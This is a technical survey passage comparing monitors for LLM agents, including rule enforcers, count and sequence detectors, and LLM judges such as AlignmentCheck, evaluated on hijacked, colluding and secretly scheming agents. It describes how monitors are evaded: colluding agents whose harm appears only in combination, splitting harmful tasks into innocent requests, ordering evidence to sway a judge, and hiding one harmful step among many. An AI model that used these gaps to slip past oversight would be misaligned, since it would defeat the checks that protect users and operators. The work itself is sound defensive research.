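If an operator knows which order of actions matters, they can write a rule for it, which needs no training data and can depend on any earlier action in the session. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes Agent-C, a system that enforces such rules while an agent works. Agent-C keeps a list of the agent's tool calls and their results. When the model proposes a new call, Agent-C checks whether the session would still obey every rule with that call added. If not, the model has to generate another call, until one complies or it reaches a retry limit.

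One rule requires a shop's customer-service agent to look up the customer's ID by email address before it opens an order. The lookup must succeed, and the order must exist and belong to that customer. Only the first requirement concerns the sequence of actions. The rest concern their content, so a log with only tool names would show a lookup followed by an opened order even if the agent had looked up one customer and opened another's order.

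Kamath and colleagues tested Agent-C on simulated customer service for a shop and an airline.

| Model | Compliance with the rules, without and with Agent-C | Tasks completed within the rules, without and with Agent-C |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 77.4% → 100% | 71.8% → 75.2% |
| GPT-5 | 83.7% → 100% | 66.1% → 70.6% |

The agents complied perfectly, as expected when software refuses every call that breaks a rule. They also completed more tasks, which is more informative because strict rules could easily have stopped them from finishing legitimate work. The guarantee covers only the rules as written, so a harmful action that no rule forbids would still go through. Kamath and colleagues found that leading language models can translate written policies into the rule language, which makes rules easier to write, but an operator still has to check that each translation matches the policy's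 meaning.

An operator who doesn't want to interfere with the agent could run the same kind of check on a finished log, if the log includes the arguments, results and other records that the rules mention. *PolicyGuide* (2026) describes an approach between monitoring and blocking, in which a separate verifier tracks a workflow during the session and sends the agent instructions for completing any required step it has missed.

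### Recurrent networks

A recurrent network stores its memory as a list of numbers, h, and updates it after each action:

h_t = tanh(W·h_{t−1} + U·x_t + b).

Here x_t is the current action, and training sets W, U and b. The function tanh keeps each number in h between −1 and 1. At every step the network transforms what it stored earlier, so an action at the start of a session usually affects the final state differently from the same action at the end. A builder can train the network on normal sessions to predict the next action, then flag sessions in which the agent often takes actions to which the network assigned a low probability. With labeled sessions, the builder can instead train it to turn the final state into a score. Simple recurrent networks tend to lose early information in long sessions. A common variant, the long short-term memory network (LSTM), reduces this problem by learning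 how much of each stored value to keep. If it keeps 99% at each step, about 90% of the value remains after ten steps, but if it keeps 90%, only about 35% remains. In principle, an LSTM can retain information about a confidential read for hundreds of steps, but unlike a precedence rule, it has to learn to do so from the training data.

### Counts and sequences on the same attacks

In *Learning Execution Contexts from System Call Distributions for Intrusion Detection* (2015), Yoon, Mohan and colleagues tested a count-based monitor and a sequence model on the same attacks. The target was a program like those on surveillance drones. Once a second, it took a picture, compressed, saved and uploaded it, and wrote a log entry over the web. They made its normal behavior more varied by having it skip the upload about half the time.

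The count-based monitor sorted the count vectors of 2,000 normal runs of the program into five clusters, which reflected the size of the picture and whether the program had uploaded it. It then measured how far each new vector x was from the nearest cluster:

d = √((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)).

This extends the z-score to several counts at once. The vector μ holds the cluster's average counts, and the matrix Σ records how much each count varies and which counts rise and fall together. The monitor flagged a run if d was too large, the program made an unfamiliar system call, or a previously constant count changed.

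The sequence model predicted each system call from the calls just before it, and flagged a run if any call had a predicted probability below 1%. Yoon and colleagues tested one version that used up to three preceding calls and another that used up to five. They ran each attack 300 times.

| Attack | Caught by counts | Caught with a memory of 3 calls | Caught with a memory of 5 calls |
|---|---|---|---|
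| Sends login details to an attacker's web server | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Uploads the picture to an attacker after the normal upload | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Uploads the picture to an attacker when the program skips its own upload | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Blanks out the picture | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Opens a command shell | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Both monitors caught the command shell because it used a system call that the program never made in normal operation. Sending the login details added network calls, which changed the counts. It also put one web request straight after another, which almost never happened in the sequence model's training data.

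An extra upload after the normal one also raised the counts. With a memory of three calls, the start of the extra upload looked like the normal move from saving the picture to uploading it. A memory of five calls was enough to show that an upload had just finished.

When the attack uploaded the picture in a run that would otherwise have had no upload, it made the same calls in the same order as a normal upload. The only important difference was the destination, which neither monitor checked. A longer memory would not have helped, because the missing information was in the content of the calls. Yoon and colleagues designed this attack to resemble normal behavior. More generally, an adversary who knows how a detector works may adapt to it, whether the detector uses counts or order.

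Blanking out the picture required no system calls, but a blank picture compresses to a much smaller file, so the program later made fewer calls to save it. The count-based monitor detected this drop. The sequence model with a memory of five calls also detected the change, because the program closed the file after an unusually short run of writes. If the attack had made the file unusually large instead, each short stretch of writes would have looked normal to the sequence model, but the count-based monitor would still have detected the higher total.

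The count-based monitor wrongly flagged 35 of 2,000 new normal runs, or 1.75%. A looser threshold reduced this to 17 without changing the results for the attacks. Yoon and colleagues report no false-alert rate for the sequence model, so the comparison covers only how many attacks each monitor caught.

They recommend using both kinds of monitor together, since a sequence model should detect small local changes that barely affect the counts. That is plausible, but their test doesn't show it. The sequence model caught nothing that the counts missed, and none of the attacks merely rearranged normal actions, as deleting a folder before backing it up would.

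## Using a language model to read the log

In the drone test by Yoon and colleagues, both monitors missed the upload of a picture to an attacker because neither checked the destination. An LLM monitor could read the destination in the log. It also needs no training on the operator's sessions, and the operator can change what it looks for by rewriting its prompt. The builder must still decide what to show the model, how much of the log to show at a time, and how to turn its answers into a score for the session.

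### What the monitor reads

A monitor that reads only the user's request and the agent's final reply cannot detect harm that the reply doesn't reveal. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, tested such a monitor on a simulated support desk by inserting single faults into correct runs. Four types of fault left the final reply unchanged, so the monitor's input was identical to its input from the correct runs. It flagged between 34% and 76% of these faults, but it flagged the correct runs just as often. When Mohammadi told the same model to check each step, it flagged every fault of these four types and none of 100 correct runs.

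A monitor that reads the steps may or may not be given the results of the tool calls. AlignmentCheck, an open-source LLM monitor from Meta, received only tool names and arguments when Abbasi and colleagues tested it. Leaving out the results shortens the input and keeps instructions planted in them from reaching the monitor, which might otherwise follow them. But it also removes useful evidence. If the email in the pump session offered the supplier $90, a monitor without the results could not detect that $90 was the confidential maximum.

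Many agents write out their reasoning before they act, and a monitor can read that too. *Measuring Harmfulness of Computer-Using Agents* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gave agents access to a computer and 52 malicious tasks, such as disabling a firewall or stealing credentials. With Claude 4 Sonnet as both agent and monitor, the monitor flagged 62% of the tasks from actions alone and 77% when it also read the agent's reasoning.

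The improvement may not come from the reasoning, because the second version of the monitor also received the task instruction, and some instructions revealed the harm. One was to copy image files "stealthily" for "unauthorized exfiltration". The 62% also excludes tasks that the agent refused without taking any action. In one case the reasoning misled the monitor. The agent had to overheat a processor and force a shutdown, and a monitor that read its reasoning mistook this for a legitimate stress test. The monitor flagged it when given only the commands.

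Information about the agent's job can help more reliably. *Intent-Aware Protection for AI Agents* (2026) compares LLM monitors that all receive the same request, ordered tool calls and results.

| What the monitor knows besides the log | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.843 |
| The agent's system prompt and other settings | 0.897 |
| A profile of the agent's purpose, authorized workflows and limits | 0.949 |

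All three monitors had the order of the actions, so the improvement came from knowing what the agent was allowed to do.

Some harm never appears in a log of tool calls. A tampered tool can read a user's credentials and send them to an attacker while returning the result the agent asked for. The operating system's record of system calls can reveal this. King, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security*, collected both kinds of record for 4,047 sessions and found that each was weak on some attacks that the other revealed. But the system-call record averaged about 3,500 events per session, which is a lot of text for a language model to read.

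### How much it reads at once

The table below compares four ways of feeding a log to a monitor. The comparison excludes the instructions given to the monitor and the answers it writes, and assumes a running summary takes 300 tokens. The longer session has 100 calls of 1,500 tokens each.

| What the monitor reads each time | Tokens read, pump session | Tokens read, 100-call session | Can it apply the ban on email after a confidential read? |
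|---|---|---|---|
| One call | 15,000 | 150,000 | No |
| Each call with everything before it | 89,200 | 7,575,000 | Yes |
| The whole session, once | 15,000 | 150,000 | Yes, but only afterward |
| Four calls with a summary of the earlier ones | 15,600 | 157,200 | Only if the summary mentions the confidential read |

Rereading everything before each of m calls of t tokens takes

t · m(m + 1) / 2

tokens, so the cost grows with roughly the square of the session's length. Some providers charge less for text that a model has recently processed. This lowers the bill, but a session twice as long still requires about four times as much rereading. Leaving out tool results can save more, because files and web pages often make up most of a log.

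### Checking each action against the request

AlignmentCheck reads each action together with the actions before it. Its procedure has four steps:

1. Put the user's request and the agent's actions so far into a prompt that also contains a few worked examples.
2. Ask a language model whether the latest action pursues a goal that the user did not set.
3. Have the model write an observation about what the agent did, a thought about whether this fits the request, and a conclusion of true or false.
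4. Repeat this after every action, and flag the session if any conclusion is true.

Meta's *Alignment Check Scanner Tutorial* shows the output for an agent that booked an appointment and sent a confirmation email, as the user had asked, but then tried to attach a malicious file. The model's output described the attachment as unrelated to the task and a security risk, and its conclusion was "true". AlignmentCheck gave the session a score of 1 and referred it to a person.

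In the pump session, AlignmentCheck might raise an alert at step 6, because updating a specification sheet does not require the company's price limits. The email at step 10 is harder to judge because the user asked for it, so only its text or the earlier confidential read could make it suspicious. Meta's documentation, *AlignmentCheck*, says that the tool reasons over the entire record and can detect injections that look harmless in isolation.

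The question in step 2 is about the user's goals, so AlignmentCheck is a poor defense against a user who wants to leak the price limits. It also can't be expected to enforce a company rule that isn't in its prompt. OpenAI's *Prompt Injection Detection* describes a similar check with the same limitation. The check compares an action with the user's goal, reports its confidence that something is wrong, and does not flag actions that reasonably serve the goal. In one example, a user asks about the weather in Tokyo, the agent calls a weather tool, and the check reports a confidence of 0.1, below the alert threshold of 0.7.

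### Judging each call alone

A cheaper monitor examines each call without the others. *ORBIT* (Hagag, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) tested one that sends each message and tool call to GPT-5 Nano, a small language model, with a description of what to look for. The model returns a suspicion score between 0 and 1. If the score is at least 0.5, the monitor blocks the call and tells the agent, which can then try something else.

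They compared it with a second monitor that used the same model and threshold but also read the agent's earlier messages. In the test, teams of GPT-5.4 agents fixed several problems in one software project. Either one compromised agent tried to insert security flaws, or two agents colluded to do harm. Each result comes from 50 runs.

| Defense | Attacks by one compromised agent that succeeded | Attacks by colluding agents that succeeded | Work completed when there was no attack |
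|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72% | 30% | 55.5% |
| Monitor without memory | 12% | 30% | 52.0% |
| Monitor with history | 12% | 34% | 57.5% |

Memory made no difference against the compromised agent, probably because the text of a single call often revealed the attack. Hagag and colleagues give the example of an edit that inserts `eval()`, a function that runs text as code. The harm is in the content of the edit, so knowing the order of steps does little to help detect it.

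Neither monitor measurably reduced collusion. Hagag and colleagues explain that each colluding agent's actions can look harmless, and that the danger comes from their combination. Even the monitor with history never read the two agents' actions together, because it kept a separate history for each agent. Testing whether memory helps against collusion would require a monitor that reads a shared log of both agents.

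Memory is essential for a precedence rule. Suppose a monitor without memory gives call s_t the score f(s_t), and the operator uses the highest of these as the session's score:

S(x) = max(f(s₁), …, f(s_m)).

A maximum is order-invariant, so the session score is too, even though the monitor has read all the text. On the pump session, this monitor would give the same score whether the agent sent the email before or after it read the price limits, as long as the text of the calls stayed the same. The number of flagged calls and their average score have the same limitation.

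### Harm spread over several requests

A user can also divide a harmful task into requests that each look innocent. Chen, Joshi and colleagues, in *Monitoring LLM Agents for Sequentially Contextual Harm*, did this with 50 agent tasks in eight categories, including fraud, harassment and disinformation. Agents refused the split tasks much less often (GPT-4o's refusal rate fell from 50% to 10%) and still completed many of them.

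Chen and colleagues then asked language models to infer from the smaller requests whether the user had a malicious purpose. The best accuracy was 86%. The monitors did much better when they could read the original harmful instruction, and much worse when the user mixed in unrelated harmless requests. More elaborate prompts and groups of monitors did not reliably help, and more capable models were not necessarily better monitors.

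Tian and colleagues also found that harm in one response was easier to catch than harm spread over many actions. Their Claude 4 Sonnet monitor caught 90% to 98% of simple malicious prompts, such as a request for a fake news story, depending on which model the agent used. On the computer tasks, which usually took several steps, it caught 67% to 87%.

To detect this kind of harm, a monitor has to read several requests together, but not necessarily in order. A request for a list of elderly customers, another for a bank's logo and a third for an urgent-sounding letter suggest fraud whatever order they come in. A monitor could therefore do well on Chen and colleagues' tasks and still be unable to tell whether an approval came before a payment.

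### Long logs and summaries

A long log is difficult to read all together. *Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents* (2026) reports a test in which one monitor's prompts could contain at most 24,000 tokens, enough for about 16 calls of the average length in the pump session. The researchers dropped longer logs, which removed 676 of 1,500 sessions from SHADE-Arena, a collection of long tasks in which some agents secretly pursue a second goal. They note that the long sessions were probably harder to judge, so dropping them made the monitor look better. An operator can't skip long sessions, because an attacker may hide in them.

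One solution is to summarize in layers, as Anthropic had proposed for monitoring. Tian and colleagues had a language model summarize each interaction, then combine the summaries into a report on what the agent did overall, which the monitor judged. This improved detection by up to 13% compared with a monitor that read the actions and reasoning directly. The gain was larger for Claude 4 Sonnet than for the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

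Tian and colleagues calculated detection rates only for malicious tasks, so they did not measure false alerts. A monitor that flagged every session would have scored 100%. Summaries may make harmful patterns easier to recognize, or they may make all sessions seem more suspicious. Running the monitor on harmless versions of the same tasks would help show which is happening.

A written summary can also keep the events but lose their order. "The agent consulted the price limits and emailed the supplier" is true of the pump session whichever the agent did first. A builder can ask the model to include the step number of every sensitive action, and can test the summaries by swapping two such actions in the log and checking whether the summary changes.

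*TRACE* (2026), short for Trajectory Risk-Aware Compression, trains a language model to condense safety-related evidence from the whole session into a small set of internal vectors. It avoids written summaries because they take extra time to generate and might omit a rare but decisive clue. A second component then uses the vectors to help judge the original log. This should make it easier to connect weak signs from distant steps, but the original log still has to fit into the model's input. The vectors are also harder for a person to check than a written summary.

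### Turning judgments into alerts

When a monitor scores each step, the simplest rule is to flag the session if any step scores above a threshold. AlignmentCheck and the monitors in Tian and colleagues' study work this way. Averaging the scores instead would let an attacker hide one harmful step among many harmless ones.

Abbasi and colleagues also needed a graded session score so they could vary the threshold. With an open model, they scored each step by the probability the model assigned to "true" and used the highest step score as the session score. With Claude Sonnet 5.5, they used the number of flagged steps.

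As with short counting windows, more steps give the any-step rule more chances to raise a false alert. The memoryless monitor that Hagag and colleagues tested blocked at least one action in 28% of harmless tasks. Raising the threshold removed the false blocks, but the compromised agent then succeeded in 30% of attacks instead of 12%.

Whether a 28% false-block rate is acceptable depends on what happens after a block. In that test the agent could try again, and the false blocks did not measurably reduce the work it completed. If each block instead sent the session to a person, and one session in a hundred were harmful, reviewers would get about 28 false alerts for every real one, even if the monitor caught every harmful session. AlignmentCheck has the same problem with an open model. Abbasi and colleagues calculate that fewer than one in ten of its alerts would be real at a 2% attack rate.

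Waiting for the monitor can also slow the agent down. In another experiment by Hagag and colleagues, agents divided up software tasks, and the monitor took so long that the agents ran out of time after about 40% of their turns.

OpenAI avoids this delay by reading its own coding agents' logs after the sessions end. *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026) describes a monitor built on GPT-5.4 Thinking that reads the agents' tool use and internal reasoning and sends suspicious cases to people. Over five months, it reviewed tens of millions of trajectories and raised about 1,000 alerts of moderate severity, many caused by OpenAI's own staff testing the system. That is about seven alerts a day, and fewer than one per 10,000 trajectories, so reviewers can realistically read them all. The figures don't show how many harmful sessions the monitor missed, and a review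 after the session can't prevent harm the agent has already done.

Reviewers can work faster if the alert points to the relevant steps. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) includes a test of this, using real coding sessions in which the user later objected to something the agent did, such as deleting saved data during a cleanup. The monitor reads the session without the objection and has to identify the decision that needed the user's approval. The experts' answers also mark the smallest set of steps that supports the finding. For a breach of a precedence rule, the alert should point to at least two steps, such as the confidential read and the email.

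### Whether LLM monitors use the order of steps

An LLM monitor that receives a log in order may still ignore the order or react to it wrongly. No published study seems to have shuffled the steps in agents' logs and measured whether LLM monitors became worse at detecting harm.

The closest test, in *Attributing Security Outcomes in LLM-Agent Evaluations* (Bounite and Iklassov, 2026), varied the order of the evidence about a single proposed action. Seven LLM judges decided whether to allow each of 98 actions, block it or ask the user, then decided again with the same evidence in a different order. The order carried no information, so the decisions should have stayed the same. Six of the judges changed their decision on between 17% and 91% of the actions, and the most stable, Gemini 3.8 Flash, changed its decision on 7%. For the three most stable judges, every change was from allowing to blocking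 or the reverse.

These judges react to order, but that doesn't show that they can use it to apply a rule. An attacker who assembles the evidence could also exploit this sensitivity by choosing the order most likely to get an action approved. Bounite and Iklassov reduced the problem by presenting the evidence in three orders and accepting a decision only when it was the same in all three. The rate of contradictory decisions about the same request, which had ranged from 3% to 47% depending on the judge, fell to at most 2%. But this took three calls to the judge instead of one, and the judges reached no decision on 5% to 65% of the actions.

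A builder can use this method for the background documents in a monitor's prompt, but not for the steps of the log, because their order is part of the evidence.

To test a monitor on a precedence rule, a builder can add two controls to the pairs with equal counts described earlier. Each set starts from a harmless session in which an approval comes before a payment:

| Version | Change | Correct response |
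|---|---|---|
| Original | None | No alert |
| Repeat | None, but run the monitor again | No alert |
| Harmless swap | Exchange two unrelated searches | No alert |
| Harmful swap | Move the payment before the approval | Alert |

The repeat is necessary because the same language model can give different answers to the same input. The harmless swap shows whether the monitor reacts to any change in the log. Suppose that, of 100 logs of each kind, the monitor flags 30 originals, 75 harmless swaps and 80 harmful swaps. It flags harmless swaps almost as often as harmful ones, so it has learned little about the rule. Comparing only the originals with the harmful swaps would wrongly suggest that it is good at using order.

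Both swaps keep the log the same length, which matters because language models can be biased by length. *BabelJudge* (2026) tests for this bias by adding redundant steps to a correct log and checking whether a judge prefers the longer version.

The builder can adapt the shuffling check to find out how much order helps on an operator's own logs. The monitor reads the tool names from each labeled session twice, first in their true order and then shuffled with a note that the order is unknown. The drop in AUROC measures how much the monitor gained from order. Averaging its scores over several shuffles reduces the effect of any one arrangement.

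## Comparing the monitors on the same agent logs

Few studies run count-based, sequence-aware and LLM monitors on the same agent logs. Abbasi and colleagues did so in October 2026, and their scores allow a rough comparison between the effects of removing the order of the calls and removing their text.

Most of their tests use AgentDrift, a collection of 12,536 synthetic sessions with 3 to 11 tool calls each. Pinjari and Saint-Germain (*AgentDrift*, 2026) used the open model Llama 3.3 70B to write the sessions, which cover email, banking, web browsing, coding and medical work.

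| Kind of session | Number | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 4,000 | The agent completes the user's task |
| Hijacked | 5,536 | The agent follows a planted instruction in at least one call |
| Resisted | 1,500 | The agent reads a planted instruction and refuses it |
| Hard negative | 1,500 | The session is harmless but looks suspicious, for example because a colleague wants a report forwarded to the company's audit address |

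Abbasi and colleagues trained their detectors on 8,775 of these sessions. The main test set has 831 hijacked sessions and 825 harmless ones, including 225 hard negatives. They scored the resisted attacks separately.

### Order and content in one table

The table below gives each detector's AUROC on that test set.

| | Tool names, counts and sizes | Text of the calls as well |
|---|---|---|
| **Order dropped** | Tool counts: 0.777<br>Behavioral totals: 0.830<br>Both together: 0.879 | Word frequencies: 0.999 |
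| **Order kept** | Recurrent network: 0.936 | Step embeddings: 0.998<br>AlignmentCheck: 0.856 |

The tool counts record how often the agent called each of 103 tools. The ten behavioral totals include the length of the session, the number of different tools, the share of calls that seem to change something, and the average size of the results, but don't identify the tools. A logistic regression takes either set of numbers, or both, multiplies each number by a weight, and adds the products to produce a score. The recurrent network reads the tool names in order and also receives the ten totals. The step-embedding detector converts the text of each call into a list of numbers and passes these lists, in order, to a small transformer.

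Three of the four detectors in the top row retain a little information about the order of the agent's calls. Two of them use the behavioral totals, which include how many times the agent called the same tool twice in a row, a count that can change if the calls are reordered. The third, the word-frequency detector, counts pairs of neighboring words as well as single words, but these pairs preserve almost nothing about the order of the calls.

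On these logs, the text improved detection more than the order of calls did. Adding the text raised the AUROC from 0.879 to 0.999 without using order, while the recurrent network, which used order but not the text, reached 0.936. Order could add almost nothing to a detector that already had the text, because the AUROC was already 0.999.

AlignmentCheck is the exception among the detectors that read text. It had no training on AgentDrift, while the others were trained on thousands of labeled sessions from the same source. It also reads the arguments of each call but not the results. Its score is therefore a poor measure of how much order and content together help a monitor.

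The near-perfect scores also overstate how useful content is for detection. Pinjari and Saint-Germain prompted the model differently for each kind of session, which created differences in wording that would not separate a real attacker's sessions from ordinary ones. For example, the token "2026" appears in 74% of the ordinary training sessions and 85% of the resisted ones, but in under 5% of the hijacked ones and none of the hard negatives. When Abbasi and colleagues masked names and removed digits, the word-frequency detector's AUROC changed by at most 0.001, so these differences must be spread over many words.

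### Whether the recurrent network's lead comes from order

The recurrent network scored 0.057 higher than the logistic regression that used both sets of totals. The 95% interval runs from 0.043 to 0.071, so the gap is unlikely to be due to the chance selection of test sessions. But the two detectors also differ in ways other than whether they can use the order of actions.

A logistic regression adds the same amount to the score for each call to a given tool, whatever else is in the session. A recurrent network can learn that a confidential read and an email together are more suspicious than the sum of their separate contributions, an interaction that depends only on the counts. It can also treat the same total differently in each domain, because the tool names indicate whether the agent is writing code or updating patient records.

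The size of the lead varies a lot when the same detectors are scored on one domain at a time:

| Domain | Both sets of totals | Recurrent network | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 0.786 | 0.916 | +0.130 |
| Email | 0.894 | 0.966 | +0.072 |
| Banking | 0.853 | 0.915 | +0.062 |
| Coding | 0.894 | 0.944 | +0.050 |
| Web | 0.927 | 0.925 | −0.002 |

In the medical domain, the logistic regression did slightly worse with the tool counts (0.786) than with the behavioral totals alone (0.793). The network may have done so much better there partly because it used the tool names better, which would not require knowing their order.

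Abbasi and colleagues report no test with shuffled calls, which would be the obvious way to find out how much of the lead comes from order. The network could be retrained on shuffled tool names, with the ten totals unchanged. Order would explain almost none of the lead if the network still scored about 0.93, and most of it if the score fell to about 0.88. Training a more flexible model, such as XGBoost, on the unordered totals would be another useful control.

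Even if a monitor's lead came from using the order of calls, it might not carry over to real attacks. In AgentDrift, the planted instruction nearly always arrives in the result of the second or third call, so the harmful calls tend to start at about the same point. A network could learn that a certain kind of call is suspicious at step 4 because the generator tended to put harmful calls there.

Detectors that used order did no better than a simple count of steps at detecting failed tasks, which is a different problem from detecting attacks. In the airline and shop tests by Naagarajan and Streif, the number of steps detected failures with an AUROC of 0.716, compared with 0.670 for a detector of repeated cycles and 0.619 for one that looked for unusual graphs of the agent's run. Asking a language model whether the task had succeeded gave 0.433, which is no better than guessing. An agent that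 gives up early can fail without repeating itself or doing anything in a strange order.

### How much of DriftNet's gain is order

Pinjari and Saint-Germain argue that AgentDrift cannot be solved without modeling the sequence. Their evidence is a logistic regression on six totals:

- the number of steps;
- the number of recipients outside the user's organization and contacts;
- whether there was any such recipient;
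- whether the agent used any outside web address;
- the number of calls to tools with names such as "send" or "delete";
- the number of different suspicious keywords, from a list of 26.

This baseline is order-invariant but needs some of the logs' content, namely addresses and keywords. Its AUROC was 0.734. It flagged 88% of full hijacks, in which every call after the planted instruction serves the attacker. But it flagged only 8% of partial hijacks, in which the agent makes one or two harmful calls and then recovers, and 23% of delayed hijacks, in which the agent makes a single harmful call later, between ordinary calls.

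Pinjari and Saint-Germain then built a sequence model, described in *DriftNet* (2026). It is a transformer that reads an embedding of each step, along with four features about outside recipients and addresses. They retrained the baseline and compared it with DriftNet on tasks that were in neither model's training data.

| | Six totals | DriftNet |
|---|---|---|
| Full hijacks caught | 90.2% | 99.8% |
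| Partial hijacks caught | 11.1% | 98.6% |
| Delayed hijacks caught | 17.1% | 93.2% |
| Harmless sessions flagged, including resisted attacks | 10.7% | 1.5% |
| F1 | 0.678 | 0.983 |

DriftNet's improvement over the baseline is very large. Besides modeling the sequence of steps, though, DriftNet receives the full text of every step, including the agent's reasoning, while the baseline receives only six numbers. Pinjari and Saint-Germain are therefore wrong to write that the comparison "isolates what sequence modeling adds".

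None of the baseline's six totals is an average, which counts against their explanation that it fails because a few harmful calls get averaged away among the ordinary ones. One email to an outside address sets the outside-recipient flag no matter how many ordinary calls surround it, and this flag had the largest weight in the baseline. A likelier explanation is that most partial and delayed hijacks involve no outside recipient. In the sessions that DriftNet missed, for example, the harmful actions included freezing a bank card and moving an email to another folder. Detecting such actions requires a better description of the content of the agent's actions.

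The word-frequency detector that Abbasi and colleagues tested provides the strongest evidence that content explains most of the gain. It reached an AUROC of 0.999 with almost no information about the order of the calls. Partial and delayed hijacks made up 365 of the 831 hijacked sessions in its test set, so it could not have scored that high if it had missed most of these hijacks.

DriftNet may also have benefited from the agent's written reasoning. When writing partial hijacks, the generator had to make the agent explain what had gone wrong before recovering. With this explanation as input, a detector hardly needs the sequence to identify the mistake. However, the step-embedding detector in the table of AUROCs, a reimplementation of DriftNet without the reasoning, reached an F1 of 0.973 on new tasks, so the reasoning was not essential.

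Retraining DriftNet without the position encodings it adds to its steps could measure what order contributes. DriftNet lets every step attend to every other and averages the outputs to judge the session, so without position encodings its session score would be order-invariant, as explained earlier. The text and the type of model would stay the same. Pinjari and Saint-Germain don't report this test or one with shuffled steps.

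The order of actions is useful for finding where an attack began, which no count vector can do. DriftNet identified the exact step at which the planted instruction arrived in 98.7% of hijacked sessions. An operator could use this to decide which actions to undo and which source to distrust. But AgentDrift makes the task easier than it would be in practice. Knowing only the type of hijack, and guessing step 3 for full hijacks and step 2 for partial and delayed ones, would give the right answer about 95% of the time.

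A detector can also process a whole trajectory without using much of its order. In *Trust No Tool*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) study malicious tools that behave normally while an agent tries them out and then do harm in the final call. Their detector, VISTA-Guard, outperforms detectors that use simpler numerical features, and they credit most of the gain to how it represents the trajectory. That representation consists largely of counts, such as the number of warnings and of results with the wrong identifier, and details of the final call. Rearranging the trial calls would not change these counts.

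### Content without order on RAS-Eval

Zavrak (2026), in *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic*, reached a similar result on a different benchmark, RAS-Eval, which has 80 tasks, such as managing files and calendars. Zavrak used 605 harmless sessions and 3,797 in which an attacker had altered the arguments of tool calls, their results or both.

Zavrak represented each session as a graph with one node per tool call, and linked two calls if they were consecutive or if text from the earlier call's result appeared in the later call's arguments. A graph neural network updated each node twice with information from its neighbors, then combined all the nodes into a score for the session.

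| Information about each call | Detector | Uses links between calls? | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool name, size of result and a numerical code for the arguments | GraphSAGE, a graph network | Yes | 0.640 |
| Embeddings of arguments and results | GraphSAGE | Yes | 0.917 |
| The same embeddings | Simple neural network | No | 0.896 |
| The same embeddings | Logistic regression | No | 0.917 |
| The same embeddings | XGBoost | No | 0.975 |

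Calls with identical arguments get the same numerical code, but the code doesn't represent their meaning. The three detectors without links take the average and the maximum of the embeddings over all calls, so they are order-invariant. XGBoost still beat the best graph network by 0.058.

The simple neural network is the closest control for the effect of the links, because it combines the calls the same way the graph networks do but does not pass information between neighbors. GraphSAGE scored 0.021 higher than this control, and another graph network scored 0.005 lower. Repeated runs of a single detector varied by about as much, so there is little sign that the links helped.

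This tests which calls are adjacent rather than their order as such, because the links between consecutive calls have no direction. A sequence and its reverse have identical links, so "approve, pay, notify" looks the same as "notify, pay, approve". The links do differ for "approve, notify, pay", because different calls are neighbors.

In the pump session, for example, the agent read the price limits at step 6 and emailed the supplier at step 10. After two rounds of updates, the node for step 8 contains information from both calls, but the links between consecutive calls don't indicate which came first. The links based on shared text might, because the software only looks for text that moves from an earlier call to a later one. If the email quoted the price limits, the two calls could be linked only if the agent had read the limits first.

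The order of actions can also make little difference on RAS-Eval because, according to Zavrak, the attacks mainly change the text of arguments and results, not which tools the agent calls. A content-blind monitor can therefore do little to detect them, whether or not it uses the sequence. Even for monitors that used the text, attacks that changed only the arguments were hard to detect. In one run, GraphSAGE caught 37% of them, compared with 87% of attacks that changed both arguments and results.

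Content was less useful on ATBench, another set of agent sessions, where half the sessions have no more than two or three calls. The best order-invariant detector had an AUROC of 0.784 there, and GraphSAGE had 0.762. The RAS-Eval scores may be too high, because all the attacked sessions came from one language model and the harmless ones from eight. A detector that uses text could partly be detecting that model's style.

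### Training and test sets that share tasks

Zavrak's score of 0.640 for tool names and sizes comes from a test on new tasks. When sessions from the same tasks appeared in both training and test sets, a graph network of another type scored much higher:

| Information about each call | Tasks shared between training and test | New tasks in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Tool name, size of result and code for the arguments | 0.898 | 0.640 |
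| Embeddings of arguments and results | 0.992 | 0.891 |

Each task tends to use its own tools and produce results of a typical size. If the same tasks appear in training and testing, a detector can memorize what the attacked and harmless versions of each task look like. For instance, it may recognize the code for an argument that an attacker substituted in several sessions. Such memorization doesn't help with new tasks. The text-based detector's performance drops less when the tasks are new, but it also benefits from shared tasks.

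The tool counts in the study by Abbasi and colleagues did not have this problem. Their AUROC was 0.788 on new tasks and 0.777 on the usual split. All the AgentDrift tasks in a domain share the same set of tools, so the tool names reveal less about the task. Operators can't assume this is true of their own agents, so they should keep whole tasks out of training when testing a monitor.

### Precision when hijacks are rare

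Half of the sessions in the main AgentDrift test were hijacked. Abbasi and colleagues also calculated results for a share of 2%. They set the threshold for the trained detectors to catch 80% of the hijacked sessions in the training data. For AlignmentCheck, they used its own rule, which flags a session if any step is flagged. The last two columns are for 1,000 sessions, 20 of them hijacked.

| Detector | Recall | False-positive rate | Precision | Alerts | Real alerts |
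|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioral totals | 0.795 | 28.4% | 0.054 | 294 | 16 |
| Tool counts and behavioral totals | 0.771 | 19.2% | 0.076 | 203 | 15 |
| Recurrent network | 0.682 | 4.5% | 0.238 | 58 | 14 |
| Word frequencies | 0.763 | 0% | 1.000 | 15 | 15 |
| AlignmentCheck with Llama 3.3 70B | 0.847 | 22.1% | 0.073 | 233 | 17 |
| AlignmentCheck with Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.874 | 31.3% | 0.054 | 324 | 17 |

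The recurrent network's AUROC is only 0.057 higher, but reviewers would have 58 alerts to read instead of 203 and would find almost as many hijacks. Part of the reduction in alerts comes from a threshold that was stricter in practice than intended, since the network caught 68% of hijacks in the test instead of 80%. But its precision was also higher on average across all thresholds, at 0.382 compared with 0.232 for the combined totals.

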